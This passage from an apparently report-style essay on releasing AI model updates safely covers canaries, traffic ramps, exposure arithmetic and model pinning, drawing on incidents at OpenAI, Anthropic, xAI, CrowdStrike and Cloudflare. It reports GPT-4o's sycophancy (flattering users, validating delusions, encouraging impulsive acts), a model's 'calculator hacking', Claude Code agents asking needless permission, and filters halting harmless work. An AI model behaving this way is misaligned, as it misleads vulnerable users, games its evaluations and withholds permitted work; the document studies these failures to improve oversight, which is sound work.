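A delay also makes it harder to find the cause. In another Azure case, a faulty update deleted an important folder, but errors began only when a customer's later update used that folder. Gandalf incorrectly flagged the later update as the cause. A chat provider faces the same difficulty if it changes a model again during the several weeks in which users come to depend on it.

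### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update on real users before releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this was one of a series of updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the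 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then tested the combined model. The offline results generally looked good, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which tracked their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said the combined model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

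OpenAI had to decide whether doubts from a few experienced people were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

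Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give more detail about the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The version that won the A/B test was known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. The warning was vaguer in OpenAI's account. Hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. In both accounts, people raised concerns before the launch, but the measured results outweighed them.

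In a commentary that shares the title of OpenAI's post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) concludes that the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the human testers. A more basic problem with the A/B trial was that OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to judge it. Flattery tends to raise approval, so this measure favored a sycophantic model. More users or a longer trial might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

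The rollback left some of the sycophancy in place. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, and described it as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Comparing a canary with a control can miss a fault that both versions share, because neither looks worse than the other. Davidovič and Beyer say that Google's system is not meant to determine whether a service is healthy in absolute terms. Google's chapter therefore recommends checking fixed targets as well as the difference between versions.

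Some possible harms were also too rare or slow to show up in average ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine ended up in hospital. These cases cannot show how common such crises were or how many the updates caused. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

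The sample-size formula implies that a trial with about 34,000 users in each arm could have detected a doubling of that rate, assuming accurate grading and enough time for the signs to appear. ChatGPT had more than enough users for this, but in the spring of 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so a larger A/B test would not have found them either.

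### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. It planned an extra trial with volunteers, a form of closed preview, for some releases.

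Later evidence suggests that OpenAI carried out some of these reforms. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. In its June 2026 post on simulated deployment, OpenAI said it had used the method's findings to identify blind spots in its tests and inform release decisions. OpenAI established only after launching GPT-5.1 that the method would have revealed the model's calculator hacking beforehand. The post gives no example of a launch that the method stopped.

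OpenAI also describes on its alignment blog how it searches past conversations for points where users become unhappy. AI judges then look for anything the model did wrong that might explain the change. Conversations where the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for model behaviour. OpenAI says it does not use mood as a training target, which avoids repeating one mistake of April 2025. But because the search starts from unhappy users, it could easily miss a model that keeps users happy by flattering them.

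OpenAI still has commercial reasons to watch approval and usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This explains why a promise to let testers block a launch can be hard to keep, though it does not show that OpenAI again released a model against its testers' advice.

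### Measures and people that can stop a launch

A canary is likely to miss faults that are rare, slow to appear, triggered only by unusual input, or not captured by its metrics. A larger canary is more likely to catch rare faults, up to a point. OpenAI says its simulation cannot reliably measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and that it still needs red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Red-teamers can also try unusual inputs that users might not send during the trial. For slow faults, the provider can keep following the first users for weeks after the release and compare them with users who stayed on the old version longer.

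When users like a fault, the provider needs a measure that does not depend on their approval. For example, it could give the model bad business plans and count how often the model points out the problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one before the April update. But no provider can write tests in advance for every change in tone, so it also needs people who can stop a launch without first producing numerical evidence.

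People can also wrongly dismiss a correct warning. During an update to Azure's computing service, Gandalf found failures in a different component and stopped the rollout. The team responsible for the update said, from past experience, that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager overrode Gandalf's decision. Gandalf stopped the rollout again at the next stage for the same reason. This time the team investigated the failures and found that its update had caused them. It had deployed a fix by the time customers in the affected regions reported problems.

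OpenAI set aside warnings from people because its measurements looked good, whereas at Azure a favorable judgment from people led to a warning in the measurements being ignored. A safer rule is to let either kind of warning stop a launch until someone has investigated it. This will delay some sound updates, especially if testers object to every change in style, so the provider should record how often each kind of warning turns out to be right.

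## How much harm a gradual traffic ramp prevents

After a new version passes its canary, a traffic ramp raises its share of traffic in steps, perhaps from 1% to 10%, 50% and finally 100%, and the provider can stop or roll back at each one. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* calls the soak period, the fixed wait at one step, "bake time" and recommends hours or days rather than minutes, with a longer wait for each new group. This gives people in different time zones, or with different work, time to use the new version as they normally would.

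A ramp is different from staged access, in which the provider selects who gets a new model. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes a phased release in September 2026, in which OpenAI gave selected businesses the model first so that they could deal with security vulnerabilities. OpenAI chose these businesses for what they could do with the model, so their experience was a poor guide to how it would work for everyone else.

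### Requests, users, organisations and regions

The simplest ramp sends a random share of requests to the new version. At 1%, this exposes far more than 1% of people, because someone who sends 50 requests a day has about a 40% chance of reaching the new version at least once. If the new version leaves clause numbers out of summaries, a lawyer might see them in one summary and not in the next, and could not say when the problem occurs.

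Providers can avoid this by ramping up the share of users instead. A common method is to use each account's name to calculate a fixed number from 0 to 99, and to serve the new version to accounts whose number is below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 1 to 10 adds accounts without moving anyone back to the old version. About the same amount of traffic reaches the new version, but at the 1% step, 99% of users don't encounter it. Because each user stays on one version, the provider can also look for faults that build up over days, and its support staff can match a complaint to a version.

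Colleagues often need to be on the same version too. If two lawyers at one firm get different summaries of the same contract, they may trust neither. A provider can therefore move whole organisations to the new version at once, although an account with 5% of all traffic doesn't fit into a 1% step. If the lawyers use a tool built on the provider's API, the provider may have little choice, because it often sees only the tool's account. The whole tool then changes version on one day, unless its developer uses a feature flag to move its users gradually, as GitLab does.

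Cloud companies often ramp by region. Microsoft's *Safe deployment of Azure Policy assignments* arranges regions in tiers so that engineers can catch a bad setting before it affects critical systems. With a language model, a fault in how it handles German contracts might not appear until the ramp reached a region with German users.

The order in which groups receive a change also affects how much harm a ramp prevents. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, has begun to deploy some changes to its free customers first and to its most critical systems more slowly. This protects the customers with the most to lose but exposes free customers to more of the risk. If free customers use the service differently, a lack of problems among them is also weaker evidence that the next group will be safe.

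### Counting full-traffic hours

One way to measure the harm from a bad version is exposure, the sum over time of the share of traffic on it:

exposure = *s*₁*t*₁ + *s*₂*t*₂ + *s*₃*t*₃ + …

where *s* is the share of traffic at each step and *t* is the number of hours spent there. The unit is a full-traffic hour. One hour with everyone on the bad version counts the same as ten hours with 10% of traffic on it.

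Suppose a provider releases the version that drops clause numbers, notices the fault after 48 hours, and takes another 6 hours to roll back. If it switched everyone at once, the faulty version would handle the equivalent of 54 hours of full traffic. If it served the new version to 1% of traffic on the first day and 10% from the second day until the rollback finished, the total would be 0.24 + 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.24 hours, or 94% less.

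This example assumes that discovery takes 48 hours however many people are using the new version. That is roughly true if a faulty job runs every second night, or if a member of staff reviews a few of the new version's answers every other day. But many faults in language models are discovered when enough users complain. Suppose the provider notices a fault only after 12 full-traffic hours of exposure, which is 500,000 conversations on a service with a million a day. If one conversation in 10,000 led to a useful complaint, the provider would have received 50 by then.

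After a switch, the provider now notices the problem in 12 hours, and total exposure is 18 by the time the rollback finishes. With the ramp, exposure reaches only 2.64 by the end of day two. On day three the provider moves to 50% of traffic, and it takes another 18.7 hours to accumulate the remaining 9.36 needed to notice the problem. The rollback at 50% adds 3, for a total of 15.

| Exposure in full-traffic hours | Noticed after 48 hours | Noticed after 12 full-traffic hours |
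|---|---|---|
| Everyone switched at once | 54 | 18 |
| Ramp of 1%, 10%, then 50% | 3.24 | 15 |

A ramp therefore helps most when detection takes a fixed amount of time, and only a little when it takes a fixed number of complaints. In the second case, the fault causes the equivalent of 12 hours of full-traffic exposure before it is discovered, with or without a ramp, so the ramp can reduce only the exposure during the rollback. It also delays discovery from 12 hours to almost 67. Holding the ramp at 10% would bring total exposure down to 12.6 full-traffic hours, but discovery would take nearly six days. A faster rollback would reduce exposure more than the three-step ramp does. With a one-hour rollback, switching everyone at once would cause 13 full-traffic hours of exposure, compared with 15 for a ramp with a six-hour rollback.

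The provider can reduce the harm done before it detects a problem by counting complaints separately for each version. Suppose it normally gets 1,000 complaints a day and the new version doubles the rate. The 1% of traffic on that version then produces 20 complaints a day where the provider would expect 10. Chance alone would produce a count that high about once in 300 days. An immediate switch leaves no group on the old version for comparison. A doubling of the total would still be obvious within hours, but a smaller increase, or one in a single product, could be much harder to recognise.

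Ramps also help less with faults that take longer to appear than the ramp lasts. If the provider moves everyone to the new version at the start of day four and notices the fault after a week, the ramp exposes users to about 117 full-traffic hours of the fault, compared with 174 for an immediate switch. Longer soak periods would reduce this exposure but delay every good update.

Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, examined this trade-off at LinkedIn, which ran more than 5,000 experiments a year. Experiments took an average of four steps to reach all users, with about six days at each step, and staff waited almost as long at 5% as at 50%. A long trial on a small share of users, which many believed was the cautious choice, can lose more money than a short trial on a larger share. In the paper's example, a change that reduces revenue by 1% is too small to detect in two weeks at 10%, but two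 days at 50% would reveal it. The slow trial is equivalent to 1.4 days at full traffic, and the fast one to 1 day.

Xu and colleagues recommend moving past the early steps as soon as the risk looks small, then staying at 50% for at least a week. An even split gives the most precise comparison, and a full week includes people who use the service only on certain days. The team replayed 484 past experiments with an algorithm that followed these rules. It would have stopped 29% of them before they reached 50%. The rest would have reached 50% in a median of 12 days, about half the time they actually took.

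A language-model provider should be careful about copying this schedule. A week at 50% is equivalent to 84 hours of exposure at full traffic, which may be acceptable for a slightly worse web page but not for a model that encourages delusions. LinkedIn's measure of risk multiplies the size of the effect by the share of users it affects and the share of traffic in the ramp. It also sets minimum values for the two shares, so a disastrous change still counts as risky when it reaches few people.

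### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become worse at programming. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes, which also affected Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

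The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete older parts of the model's reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, to make the session cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. As Claude kept working, it lost more of the record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

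The third change was the cap on reply length, which Anthropic shipped with Opus 4.7 on 16 April because the new model was wordy. The added line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and, for most tasks, final replies to 100 words. Anthropic had tested the change internally for several weeks and found no regressions.

| In force | Change | Models | Users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those who kept the default |
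| 26 March to 10 April | Repeated deletion of reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those who resumed a session after an hour |
| 16 to 20 April | Cap on reply length | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | All users of these models in Claude Code |

Two of the faults overlapped for 12 days, and between 10 and 16 April none was active. A user who had raised the effort setting and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Another user who often returned to old sessions could have had trouble from late March, seen it disappear, and then had a different problem a week later. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". It began investigating in early March but at first could not easily distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback.

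Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the problems at first, either in their own use or in tests. Some of them were running a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also hid the deletion bug. One ran on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

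Anthropic called the idle sessions a corner case. Willison wrote that he had 11 such sessions open and thought he spent more time in them than in new ones. A ramp that picked users at random would have included some people who worked like him, even if few Anthropic employees did.

Before Anthropic explained the decline, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted from studying the code first to editing it straight away. TechRadar reported that in early March her team's automatic checks caught no cases of Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission, but afterwards they caught about 10 a day. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that Anthropic did not confirm everything in Laurenzo's report, although the symptoms fit the three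 causes closely.

Anthropic discovered the effect of the reply cap only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Users would have struggled to identify such a small change from their own sessions, particularly just after two larger faults.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the public build. It also promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for "any change that could trade off against intelligence", which requires someone to recognise the risk beforehand. Anthropic had designed the deletion of old reasoning to improve efficiency, so a team might sincerely have decided it did not need a ramp.

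A ramp would have helped more with some of the three changes than with others. Most users kept the lower effort setting, so its 34 days amounted to more than 17 full-traffic days of exposure if each user counts equally. But complaints arrived soon after the change, so Anthropic knew for most of that time that users disliked the setting, and a ramp that finished in the first week would have prevented little of that exposure. A ramp would have been more useful for the deletion bug, because comparing resumed sessions on the old and new versions could have revealed the extra cost of each turn, and therefore the bug, without any complaints.

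Ramps can also add to the confusion by keeping more versions in use at once. Three changes that are each on for some users and off for others produce eight combinations. The provider can still separate their effects if it assigns users to each change independently and at random, and records which users have which changes. It can also keep a small group on the old settings throughout. LinkedIn sometimes withholds a change from about 5% of users for more than a month to see whether its effect lasts. With such a group, Anthropic could have compared April's Claude Code directly with February's.

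### Changes that skip the ramp

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. The company already staged some updates. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the software went first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to other customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

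The faulty update was a file of what CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, which specifies the suspicious behaviour the software should look for. CrowdStrike classed these files as configuration data, not code, and released them without the stages. Customers who had deliberately stayed on an older version still got the file if their software dated from February 2024 or later.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a file whose template had 21 fields, while the software supplied only 20 values. Earlier files had accepted anything in the last field, so the software had never needed to read it. The new file required a specific match there, and the software crashed when it tried to read the missing value. Four earlier files based on the same template had worked, which was one reason CrowdStrike trusted the new ones.

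CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, so exposure was at most 1.3 full-traffic hours. Because crashes show up quickly, a first step of 1% would probably have spared nearly all the machines. But withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed. Ten days passed before CrowdStrike reported that the number of connected Windows machines was back to about 99% of its earlier level. When one encounter with a fault does lasting damage, as it would if an AI agent deleted a customer's files, the number of people reached is a better measure of harm than the number of hours.

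CrowdStrike now sends these files out in stages, with a wait at each, and lets customers decide when and where to install them. Microsoft had already adopted a similar rule for its Azure cloud, where all code and configuration updates go through defined stages.

Changes to an AI product's prompts, settings and filters can bypass a ramp in the same way. Staff can edit them quickly without retraining the model, and may think of them as configuration too. In February 2025 an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI removed the instruction after users of X pointed it out. An xAI executive took this as a sign that publishing the prompt worked, though it helped only after the instruction had reached the public.

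Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* traces the outdated instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 to an update of other code, not an edit to the prompt. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. If it applied to every reply, that would mean 16 hours of exposure at full traffic. A prompt edit can also fix a problem. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that a few days later xAI changed the system prompt of its newest model after users found it searching for Musk's opinions before answering.

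The change to Claude Code's default effort was a settings change. Filters are perhaps the easiest of the three to overlook, because they can stop legitimate work without changing how the model writes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that GPT-6 Astra's safety checks might sometimes interrupt harmless tasks, including some that seem unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but an API customer's task stops. OpenAI planned to keep adjusting the checks after launch, and each adjustment could interrupt a different set of tasks.

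A provider can ramp all of these changes by user, just as it ramps a new model. Ramping misuse filters is awkward, because anyone still on the old filter can exploit any gap the new one is meant to close.

### A fast lane for urgent fixes

A gradual ramp slows the release of fixes as well as the spread of faults. If a provider releases a fix to 1% of traffic on day one, 10% on day two, 50% on day three and all traffic after that, the faulty version still handles the equivalent of about 57 hours of full traffic. That is too long for a security hole or a model that is harming people.

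Providers can deal with this by preparing a shorter ramp for emergencies. Microsoft advises teams to decide in advance who may approve its use and under what conditions. The approver can shorten the waits and speed up the tests, but the team should still run the tests as soon as it can, alongside the release if necessary. With a ramp of one hour at 10% and one hour at 50%, users would face the old fault for only 1.4 full-traffic hours. If the fix itself were broken and the provider noticed within the first hour, a six-hour rollback would bring exposure to the new fault to 0.7 full-traffic hours, compared with 7 for an immediate switch.

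A fast rollout is safest when the provider is returning to a version that served users until recently, because it already knows how that version behaves. New fixes are riskier because people write them under pressure, and a quick prompt edit, such as the one OpenAI made the night before it began to withdraw the GPT-4o update, changes every conversation it reaches.

A fast release route can fail even when the urgent fix itself is released in stages (Cloudflare, 2025). On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. They noticed that an internal testing tool did not support the change, so they turned the tool off through a separate system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

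Turning off the tool exposed an old bug. Customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic got errors for some 25 minutes, equivalent to about 7 minutes of errors on all traffic. The engineers had followed an established procedure and used a kill switch that had worked in past incidents, but nobody had used it on this type of rule before. This second change was not urgent, since the tool had no effect on customers' traffic, but it went out instantly because an instant route was available.

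Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage two weeks earlier, also after a change that spread to its whole network, and had not finished building the safeguards it planned in response. By May 2026 the company was releasing most configuration changes gradually, with automatic monitoring and rollback. Gradual releases could still be frequent. One Cloudflare system started more than 50 deployments in a single week, often with several in progress at once.

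AI providers will most often need a faster rollout for filters, because people keep finding new ways to make models misbehave. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to respond to such discoveries for Astra. A filter written overnight to stop one attack might also block every contract that mentions penetration testing, the authorised hacking that firms pay for to check their own security. Running the filter on 10% of traffic for an hour would give the provider a chance to find the problem before it affected all customers.

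## What a pinned model version keeps fixed

Pinning lets customers decide when their own products change, whereas a ramp lets the provider decide how fast a new version spreads. If the provider releases a new version of the contract tool's model on a Tuesday and the tool's developer has pinned a snapshot, Wednesday's contracts go to the same model as Monday's. If the tool calls an alias instead, contracts go to the new model as soon as the provider points the alias to it, even though nobody has edited the tool.

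According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, developers can use a snapshot to lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". A pin fixes the weights, but several other things that affect the answers can still change.

### Which model names move

Anthropic used to put a date in the name of every snapshot. In September 2025, its *Models overview* recommended dated names such as claude-sonnet-4-20250514 for commercial products and aliases for experiments. The company typically moved an alias to a new snapshot within a week of its release.

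Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has left dates out of snapshot names. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 identifies a single snapshot, and Anthropic releases any update to a model of this kind under a new name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it "a common misconception" that an undated name always leads to the latest version. The older name claude-sonnet-4-5, however, is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model.

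OpenAI has also used both aliases and snapshot names. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked when gpt-4o had begun to point to the August 2024 snapshot. The reply listed the current target of each alias but not the date it had last changed. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o already existed at the time, so an alias does not necessarily point to the newest version.

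GPT-6 Astra has only one listed snapshot, named gpt-6-astra. OpenAI could later release a dated version and turn the short name into an alias, but that would contradict a comment by Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025). Sanders said the company would give a changed model a new API name and never changes models silently, with chatgpt-4o-latest as an explicit exception. A version number in a name also doesn't guarantee that the model stays fixed. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI pointed gpt-5.2-chat-latest to the model that ChatGPT was then using.

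On 21 January 2026, Google switched its aliases gemini-pro-latest and gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, both still previews. It switched gemini-flash-latest again on 19 May, to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Requests for a more specific name can also go to a different model. From 6 May 2025, requests for gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 went to a version released that day, despite the March date in the name.

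| Name in the request | What answers it once a newer version exists |
|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | The same snapshot |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | The newest dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | The same snapshot |
| gpt-6-astra | The same snapshot, as OpenAI now describes it |
| chat-latest | The latest model in ChatGPT |
| gemini-flash-latest | Whichever model Google has assigned to the name |
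| gemini-3.7-flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash, since 8 October 2026 |

Google began sending those requests to the successor only eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash. A developer therefore needs to check the provider's rules for each model name, including what happens after deprecation.

### Automatic upgrades on Microsoft's platform

On Microsoft's Azure cloud, a customer creates a deployment of an OpenAI model, gives it a name and chooses a version. The customer's code calls the deployment by that name, so the model version can change without a code change. Microsoft's *Working with models* describes three settings that determine when the version changes.

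| Setting | When Microsoft makes a new version the default | When the current version retires |
|---|---|---|
| OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable | The deployment moves to it within two weeks | The deployment moves to the current default |
| OnceCurrentVersionExpired | The deployment stays on its version | The deployment moves to the current default |
| NoAutoUpgrade | The deployment stays on its version | The deployment stops working |

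If a developer selects a model version but does not choose an upgrade setting, the default setting keeps that version until its retirement date and then upgrades it automatically.

The best choice depends on whether an outage or an untested model would do more harm. If the contract tool stops working, the lawyers notice at once and can read the contracts themselves, but if it switches overnight to a model that omits clause numbers, they might rely on a bad summary. The tool's developer might therefore prefer NoAutoUpgrade, with a reminder to migrate well before the deadline. For a chatbot that suggests recipes, an imperfect replacement is probably better than an error message.

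Microsoft recommends the first setting for early testing. According to its guide to model versions, Microsoft notifies customers at least two weeks before a version becomes the default, and the upgrade follows within another two weeks. Customers may therefore have only two to four weeks between the notice and the upgrade, which would be enough for the simple migrations in GitLab's schedule but not for the complex ones. They can return to the previous version until Microsoft retires it. In regions that do not yet have the new version, Microsoft installs it as part of the upgrade, so customers there may be unable to test it locally first.

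These settings apply only to standard deployments. Customers with reserved capacity decide when to migrate. They can have Microsoft move an existing deployment to a new model, but traffic then shifts over 20 to 30 minutes, which is too short for a soak period. Or they can create a second deployment and run their own canary by moving traffic to it at their own pace, but they need enough quota for both deployments.

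### What can change under the same name

Anthropic says it does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but it does update the surrounding infrastructure, including the request router, the safety classifiers (filters that look for harmful content) and the code that selects tokens. If a previously stable model starts behaving differently, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause.

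| Layer | Does pinning the model fix it? | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Nothing, if the provider keeps its promise |
| Chips and compiler | No | Rounding, and which faults appear |
| Token selection | No | Which candidate tokens the system considers |
| Image processing | No | What the model receives from a picture |
| Routing | No | Which group of servers answers |
| Safety filters | No | Which requests the system stops |
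| Search and other tools | No | The material the model works from |
| API rules | No | Accepted settings, field names and error codes |

The chips and compiler affect the output through rounding. Suppose a chip keeps four significant digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 and does the same after the next addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds up to 1,001. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change with different hardware, or on the same hardware when it processes a different number of requests together. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

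A model can change under a fixed name because its provider repairs a bug. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 read images and told customers they did not need to do anything. When it fixed a similar bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that September, it advised them to rerun their evaluations. Rerunning them is safer for any product that depends on images, since a developer may have adjusted a prompt to work around the bug.

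Besides the filters that can interrupt harmless tasks, OpenAI separately checks some GPT-6 Astra requests for signs of misaligned behaviour. This check can raise an alert or stop the conversation for review.

A change to the API's rules can break a product even if the model's answers stay the same. On 6 May 2026, Google announced a new response format for its Interactions API that replaced the "outputs" field with "steps". The new format became the default on 26 May, and Google scheduled the old one for removal on 8 June. Software that looked for the old field would then fail, whichever model it had pinned. In September, OpenAI changed its error codes to distinguish a customer whose traffic had risen too fast from an overloaded server. Products that retry failed requests might have to handle the two cases separately.

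Azure customers can specify an API version as well as a model version. Specifying the API version keeps the format of requests and responses stable, but not the model's behaviour. In its API reference, OpenAI treats changes in behaviour between snapshots as backwards-compatible. By that definition, a new snapshot that dropped clause numbers from every summary would not be a breaking change.

### Three faults in pinned models in 2025

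In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse while the model names stayed the same. Pinning claude-sonnet-4-20250514, as Anthropic recommended, did not protect customers from these faults.

| Fault | Models | Began | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix from 4 September, complete by 18 September |
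| Wrong characters in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Rollback on 2 September |
| Most likely token dropped | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 26 August | Rollbacks from 4 September |

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, which led to the peak of 16% two days later.

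The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that used Google's chips. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third was the compiler bug that an earlier workaround had been hiding. Anthropic had added the workaround in December 2024 because the system sometimes dropped the most likely token. Two parts of the calculation used different precision, 16-bit and 32-bit, and could rank different tokens first. New code in August 2025 corrected this mismatch, but without the workaround the system relied fully on a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The method's errors should have affected only unlikely tokens, but for some models and batch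 sizes (the number of requests processed together) it returned completely wrong results.

This made the bug very hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The outcome also depended on which operations ran before or after and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open the investigation that found the faults until late in the month, partly because its evaluations did not detect the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one bad token may not affect the final answer. The first fault was also rare. At 0.8% misrouting, only about eight questions in a 1,000-question benchmark would reach the wrong servers. Even if the model got all eight wrong, its score would fall by less than a point, and chance alone can shift a score of around 80% by about 1.3 points.

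At the worst hour's rate, about 160 of those questions would have gone to the wrong servers. If a quarter of their answers had changed from right to wrong, the score would have dropped by 4 points. But a test can detect such a drop only if its requests go through the same router as customers' requests. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, partly to catch such errors.

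Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault. The reports they received described different symptoms, at different rates, on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, because such changes were routine.

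The repair also changed the outputs slightly. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and used higher precision for some operations. It warned that a few customers might need to readjust top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens. A pinned model's behaviour could therefore change when the fault appeared and again when Anthropic fixed it.

In September 2025, Anthropic told customers that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform. The faults show that answers could differ between platforms even if the weights were identical. The second and third faults did not affect Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. A developer who had sent the same test cases to Sonnet 4 through Anthropic and through Bedrock might have noticed stray characters only in the answers from Anthropic. That would have suggested a problem with the servers rather than the weights,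 and the developer could have moved traffic to Bedrock.

### How outsiders have tested for silent changes

Customers have suspected unannounced changes for years. When users complained in 2023 that OpenAI's models were getting worse, the company replied that models in its API did not change unless it told customers. Willison (2023) pointed out that the company had not mentioned ChatGPT in this reply.

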